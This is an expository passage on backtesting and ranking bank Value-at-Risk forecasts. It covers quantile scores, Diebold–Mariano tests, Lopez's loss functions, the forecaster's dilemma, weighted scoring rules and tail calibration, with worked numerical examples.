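The model's 99.9% VaR is a little over half the correct value, and losses exceed it eight times as often as they should. But a test that counts breaches of the 95% VaR would reject this model no more often than a correct one, however many years of data the bank collected.

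A model can even overstate the 95% VaR while understating the 99.9% VaR. If the bank's VaRs stayed as they are in the table but every loss were a third smaller, its 95% VaR would be 50% too high, and the 95% test would detect this in 77% of years. The 99% VaR would also be too high, with a true breach rate of 0.5% and no breaches in 26% of years. Yet losses would still exceed the 99.9% VaR on 0.19% of days, almost twice the intended rate. If the bank responded to the 95% test by cutting all its VaRs by a third, it would correct the 95% VaR but raise the breach rate at 99.9% to 0.8%.

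To draw a conclusion about 99.9% from a test at 95%, the reviewer must assume that the model has the right ratio between the two VaRs. The ratio is 1.88 for a normal distribution with a mean of zero and 3.36 for the t distribution in the example. If the bank has chosen the right family of distributions and misjudged only its scale, the VaRs at 95% and 99.9% are wrong by the same proportion.

A weaker assumption is that large losses follow a power law, so the probability of a loss above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$. Losses above the 99.9% VaR are 50 times rarer than losses above the 95% VaR, which gives

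$$\mathrm{VaR}_{99.9\%}=50^{1/a}\,\mathrm{VaR}_{95\%}.$$

The ratio of the 99.9% VaR to the 95% VaR is 3.7 if $a$ is three and 2.2 if it is five, so the reviewer needs a good estimate of $a$. With $k$ losses above the threshold, the standard error of the usual estimate is about $a/\sqrt{k}$. One year provides about 12.5 losses above a correct 95% VaR. If the estimate of $a$ is four, a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 6.2, and the ratio could be between 1.9 and nine. Four years of data narrow the ratio's range to between 2.2 and 3.9.

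Those ranges assume that the power law already holds at 95%, which may not be true. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom follows a power law with $a=4$ far enough into the tail, but extrapolating with that power law from the 95% VaR gives a ratio of 99.9% VaR to 95% VaR of 2.7 instead of 3.36, which makes the 99.9% VaR about 21% too low.

Putting more weight on extreme levels reduces the need to extrapolate, but Gordy and McNeil warn that one or two large PIT values can then determine the result. They also point out that if a supervisor wants to check only the coverage of the 99% VaR, the 99% breach count contains all the relevant information. Tests at other levels gain power only if the supervisor also cares about those levels or assumes how errors there relate to the error at 99%.

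The assumption is especially hard to justify for a bank that uses historical simulation. In 500 days of data, about 25 losses exceed the 95% VaR, but on average only 0.5 exceed the 99.9% VaR. The bank can't reliably estimate the 99.9% VaR from its data alone, so it must choose a tail shape, and passing a test at 95% is no evidence that it chose well.

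## Can forecasts be ranked by scores when none has been breached?

Scores can rank two VaR forecasts that no loss has exceeded, but they always put the lower VaR first. The lower VaR may well be better in a calm market, but the ranking doesn't show which would remain reliable in a crisis.

A scoring function gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, and the forecast with the lowest average penalty ranks first. Unlike a pass-or-fail backtest, this ranking doesn't require assuming that a model is exactly right.

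### The quantile score

The usual scoring function for VaR is the quantile score. For a forecast $v$ and a loss $L$, it is

$$S(v,L)=p\,v+\max(L-v,\,0).$$

A bank with a 99% VaR of 10 million gets 0.1 points on every day without a breach. If it loses 12.7 million in a day, it gets 2.8 points: the same 0.1, plus 2.7 for the 2.7 million lost beyond the VaR.

Raising the VaR by a small amount adds $p$ times that amount to the score every day and subtracts the full amount on each day with a breach. The increase therefore lowers the expected score if the probability of a breach is above $p$ and raises it if the probability is below $p$. The expected score is lowest when the two are equal, which is the definition of a correct VaR, so a bank minimizes its expected score by reporting the VaR it believes is correct.

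Statisticians call a scoring function with this property consistent. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and Backtesting*, point out that if two VaR forecasts are both too high or both too low, the one closer to the true VaR also has the better expected score.

### Comparative backtests

A difference in average scores may be due to chance. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the daily difference $d_t$ between the scores of two forecasts and compares its average with its estimated standard error:

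$$DM=\sqrt{T}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma}.$$

In large samples, the statistic is approximately standard normal if the two forecasts have equal expected scores. The estimate $\hat\sigma$ can allow for correlation between one day's difference and the next.

Nolde and Ziegel study a proposal to use this test in bank supervision. The supervisor picks a standard model and compares the bank's own model with it. A test at the 5% level on $d_t$, the bank's score minus the standard model's, gives three zones.

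| Statistic | Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1.64 | Green | The bank's model is significantly better |
| −1.64 to 1.64 | Yellow | Neither model is clearly better |
| Above 1.64 | Red | The bank's model is significantly worse |

The yellow zone exists because the supervisor could choose either of two null hypotheses. If the null is that the bank's model is at least as good as the standard one, the bank passes unless the data show otherwise, so yellow counts as a pass. Ordinary backtests give the bank the same benefit of the doubt. If the null is that the bank's model is at most as good, the bank fails unless the data show that its model is better, so yellow counts as a failure. Nolde and Ziegel consider the second null more prudent because it limits the chance of accepting an inferior model.

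Their simulations show that scores can reveal differences in forecast quality that a breach count misses. They generated returns with changing volatility and compared ten forecasting methods over 5,000 days. Two methods that assumed the wrong distribution when estimating volatility produced 99% VaRs with a breach rate of 1.0%, the expected rate. These two methods' quantile scores were still about 3% worse than those of the best possible forecast, which had a breach rate of 0.9%.

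### Two models without a breach

Suppose model A's VaR is 10 million every day for a year and model B's is 15 million. No loss exceeds 10 million. Over 250 days, A scores $250\times0.01\times10=25$ points and B scores 37.5. A's score is better by 12.5 points solely because its VaR is lower.

Each loss above 15 million would reduce A's lead over B by 5 points. The lead would therefore disappear at $12.5/5=2.5$ such losses, the number of breaches expected in 250 days under a 99% VaR. A loss between 10 and 15 million would reduce the lead by less than 5 points.

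The gap between the two VaRs doesn't affect this turning point, because A's lead and the penalty for each large loss are both proportional to it. If model C reports 5 million and the year's largest loss is 4.9 million, C scores better than both A and B. An even lower VaR would score better still. Among VaRs held constant all year, the one equal to the third-largest loss, which two losses exceed, would have scored best.

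Another consistent scoring function wouldn't change the ranking. Nolde and Ziegel give the general form for VaR, which can be written as

$$S(v,L)=p\,G(v)+\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}\,[G(L)-G(v)],$$

where $G$ is any increasing function. Setting $G(v)=v$ gives the quantile score, and Nolde and Ziegel also use the logarithm. Without a breach only $p\,G(v)$ remains, so the lower VaR wins whatever $G$ is, and the turning point is still 2.5 losses above the higher VaR. The scores they use for VaR and expected shortfall together behave similarly. With no breaches, they favour a low VaR and an expected shortfall barely above it, which would mean that losses never go far beyond the VaR.

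The lower of two VaRs is likely to be the better one if both are far too high, but it can also get the better score when it is too low. Suppose losses are normally distributed, the correct VaR is 10 million and a competing model reports 9 million, which is 10% too low. The lower VaR gets the better score in almost a third of all years, and in about 96% of the years when no loss exceeds 10 million.

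### False certainty from the Diebold–Mariano test

In the example, A's score is 0.05 points lower than B's every day. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic, like the Wald statistic for coverage, requires division by zero.

Real VaRs change from day to day, so a program can compute the test statistic. If the daily score difference averages −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and its variations are independent, the statistic is about −79. A bank using model A would be deep in the green zone if model B were the standard, while a bank using B would be deep in the red zone if A were the standard. However, all the measured variation comes from the forecasts, because the sample contains none of the large losses that could reverse the ranking. A cautious bank could therefore fail after a year without breaches, which cannot happen under the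 traffic-light rule.

The general problem is that the sample size is the number of exceedances, as *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) states in its subtitle. Comparisons by quantile score depend on the days with breaches, and the normal approximation behind the Diebold–Mariano test fails when there are few breaches. Nolde and Ziegel found that their rankings became fairly stable only with at least 1,000 days of data, and they warn that 250 days can give badly distorted results. Recent comparisons use long records. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) averages its scores over 1,800 days at a breach rate of 2.5%, so a correct model would have 45 breaches on average.

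Nolde and Ziegel recommend two stages, with a calibration test first and the comparison only for models that pass. The simplest calibration test they suggest also breaks down without breaches. It adds up the daily gaps between the promised breach rate and the breach record, squares the total and divides by the sum of the squared gaps. In an empty year every gap is 0.01, so the statistic is

$$\frac{(250\times0.01)^2}{250\times0.01^2}=250,$$

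compared with a critical value of 3.84. The test would reject any VaR after just four days without a breach. Nolde and Ziegel mention that an exact binomial test is available for one-day forecasts, and a supervisor should use that instead. A bank with no breaches would then pass the first stage after a year, and the second stage would favour whichever model had the lower VaR.

### What a crisis adds to the ranking

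Scores become far more informative once the record includes a crisis. The bank discussed earlier keeps its VaR at 10 million throughout, although one year in twelve is a crisis. The table compares its expected quantile score with those of a constant VaR of 15 million and a VaR that is correct every day (about 8 million in calm years and 18 million in the crisis).

| VaR | Calm year | Crisis year | All twelve years |
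|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 million | 25.5 | 117.4 | 398 |
| Always 15 million | 37.5 | 57.8 | 470 |
| Correct every day | 23.2 | 52.0 | 307 |

Over the full cycle, the quantile score separates the constant 10 million VaR from the correct one, which a coverage test could not do. But the crisis year contributes 65 of the 91 points between them, while a calm year contributes only 2.4.

The constant 15 million VaR scores worse than the constant 10 million VaR over the twelve years, although it scores much better in the crisis. The quantile score counts a point the same whether it comes from a calm year or a crisis. A supervisor who cares more about crises would need a different criterion.

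### Lopez's loss functions

Lopez proposed scores that reflect a supervisor's concerns more directly. All three charge the bank only for breaches.

- The binomial loss function charges 1 for each breach.
- The zone loss function charges the increase in the capital multiplier under the 1996 rule, which is zero for up to four breaches.
- The magnitude loss function charges $1+(L-v)^2$ for each breach, so a larger excess costs more.

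A model without breaches gets a perfect score of zero on all three, whether its VaR is 10 million or 10 billion. The quantile score avoids this by also penalizing a higher VaR.

Lopez simulated 1,000 years of standard normal returns and compared the true model with several wrong ones. The table gives the share of years in which each loss function gave the true model the better score, and how often Kupiec's test rejected the wrong model.

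| Wrong model's VaR | Binomial | Zone | Magnitude | Kupiec's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% too low | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.2% |
| 13% too low | 94.4% | 66.8% | 99.7% | 30.4% |
| 12% too high | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29.7% |
| 22% too high | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

The zeros were inevitable because a VaR that is higher every day can't have more breaches or larger excesses, so its score is never worse. Lopez finds this acceptable for a supervisor, but it contradicts the paper's claim that accurate VaRs generally get the lowest possible score. In about seven years out of eight, the quantile score would rank the true model above the one that is 22% too high. Kupiec's test detects the two overstated VaRs almost entirely through years with no breaches, which make up about 31% and 58% of their years.

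The high figures for understated VaRs are also less impressive than they look, because a model whose VaR is lower every day can never score better than the true model. The percentages mostly show how often the two scores differ, and they don't give a supervisor a cut-off for judging a single bank.

Lopez suggests judging a bank's score by simulating the distribution of scores under an assumed model of returns and finding the percentile of the bank's score. In one example with five simulated years of changing volatility, a historical simulation model had 11 and 14 breaches in the second and third years, with magnitude scores of 58 and 508. In the fifth year it had no breaches and a perfect score of zero, while the true model had two breaches and scored 15.6. The wrong model scored best soon after its worst years, probably because the large losses in its data had pushed its VaR up.

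Lopez suggests adding a penalty for fewer than four breaches to catch overly cautious models. Such a penalty needs care, because a correct model has fewer than four breaches in about three years out of four. Another weakness of the magnitude function is that its ranking can depend on the unit of measurement. An excess of 3 million adds 10 points if losses are measured in millions, but barely more than 1 if they are measured in billions. Quantile scores avoid this problem because changing the unit multiplies them all by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

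### Judging forecasts only on extreme days

Calm days provide little information about a crisis, but a supervisor who ignored them and compared models only on days with very large losses would reward exaggerated forecasts. On a day with a loss of 20 million, a VaR of 15 million scores better than one of 10 million, and a VaR of 20 million scores better than either, regardless of how probable such a loss was beforehand.

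Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. The "perfect" forecaster knows the true average for each case, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

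Lerch and colleagues found the same thing with real forecasts of American growth and inflation. A model with changing volatility scored best over all quarters from 1985 to 2011, but a simpler model with constant volatility beat it when they kept only the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models they compared seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

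*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters whose work gets attention only after disasters have an incentive to predict too many, because nobody checks their false alarms. Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring all cases. They also accept grouping days by forecast, so a supervisor could look separately at days on which a model predicted high risk.

### Weighted scores for the whole distribution

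If a bank reports its full forecast distribution, a supervisor can emphasise large losses without discarding the other days. One basic tool is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes the squared error of the forecast probability at every possible threshold and adds these up. The threshold-weighted version counts some thresholds more than others:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,L)=\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{L\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

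Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a loss no larger than $z$. Setting $w(z)$ to 1 above 10 million and 0 below it focuses the score on large losses, and forecasters still minimise their expected score by reporting what they believe. In the simulation with the extremist, this kind of weighting ranked the perfect forecaster first again.

But if no loss exceeds the threshold, the weighted score depends only on the forecasts, and Lerch and colleagues show that the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. The censored likelihood score has the same problem. It uses the exact size of losses above the threshold but only the forecast probability of staying below it on other days. Suppose models A and B both assume normal losses. With a threshold of 10 million, A predicts a 1% chance of exceeding it each day and B predicts 6%. After a year with no breaches, A scores 13.1 points higher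 because the record is about 480,000 times as likely under A as under B. This is strong evidence against B's normal distribution in that year's market, but it is not evidence about the size of losses beyond 10 million. A third variant, the conditional likelihood score, gives every model zero in such a year, so it cannot rank them.

Lerch and colleagues also found that weighting did little to increase statistical power. They simulated 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a partly heavy-tailed forecast with a normal one. As they raised the threshold, the weighted tests favoured the better, partly heavy-tailed forecast less often, and two of the three increasingly favoured the normal one. The ordinary logarithmic score, which penalises forecasts that gave the outcome a low probability density, often did as well or better. If A is correct in the example above, its expected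 lead over B on that score is about 32 points a year, because ordinary gains and losses also count. However, ordinary days can dominate the result, as they can in PIT tests of the whole distribution.

### Tail properties that scores cannot assess

Some features of extreme losses cannot be assessed with scores, even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for a class of features that includes the tail index, which describes how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows.

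Their argument uses mixtures. Let $G$ be the true distribution of losses and $F$ one with a much heavier tail. A forecaster reports $G$ with a small share $\lambda$ of $F$ mixed in. Far enough into the tail, $F$ dominates however small $\lambda$ is, so the forecast has the tail index of $F$. For any score that honest forecasts minimise, however, the expected penalty for this mistake is at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\times(\text{the penalty for forecasting } G \text{ when } F \text{ is true}).$$

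When $\lambda$ is one in a million, the penalty is almost zero even though the tail index is completely wrong. Weighting the score towards large losses doesn't help, because the proof also covers weighted scores.

This result doesn't rule out comparing VaRs. Brehmer and Strokorb note that a high quantile such as VaR is a less extreme feature of the distribution, and the quantile score identifies it correctly given enough data. Expected shortfall can also be scored together with VaR. The practical obstacle for a 99% or 99.9% VaR is that there are few breaches. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates machine-learning forecasts with scores, lists both limits: similar scores need not mean similar tails, and rare events can require large samples.

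### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduced a direct check of the tail that supplements scores. The check is whether losses exceed a high threshold as often as the model predicts, and whether their sizes beyond the threshold follow the predicted distribution.

A forecast can pass the usual check of the whole distribution and fail a check of its tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) gives an example in which the forecaster averages the true distribution with a copy of it shifted up or down at random. The PIT values are uniform, yet the forecast is not calibrated in the tail. According to the paper, a forecast can also be calibrated in the tail and fail the check of the whole distribution.

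Weather forecasters have begun to use the method. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies it because a model can be reliable on average and still be overconfident about extremes. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) adds a check that depends on the conditions in which each forecast was made, and uses it to correct the forecast. For VaR, such a check could show that a model's estimates are too high in calm markets and too low in turbulent ones, provided the data include both.

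For a 99% VaR with no breaches, checking tail calibration at the VaR threshold adds nothing to a coverage test. Its first part compares zero breaches with the 2.5 expected, as a coverage test does, and its second has no losses to examine, so the analyst has to lower the threshold. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) does this for the censored likelihood score, choosing a tail level that leaves enough outcomes in each tail and letting the threshold move with recent data. Lowering the threshold to 95% provides some losses to examine, but it has the same extrapolation problem as other tests at lower confidence levels.

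*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* adds a penalty for poor tail calibration to the score a model minimises during training. A bank could use this to build a better VaR model, but only if its training data contain enough large losses to calculate the penalty.
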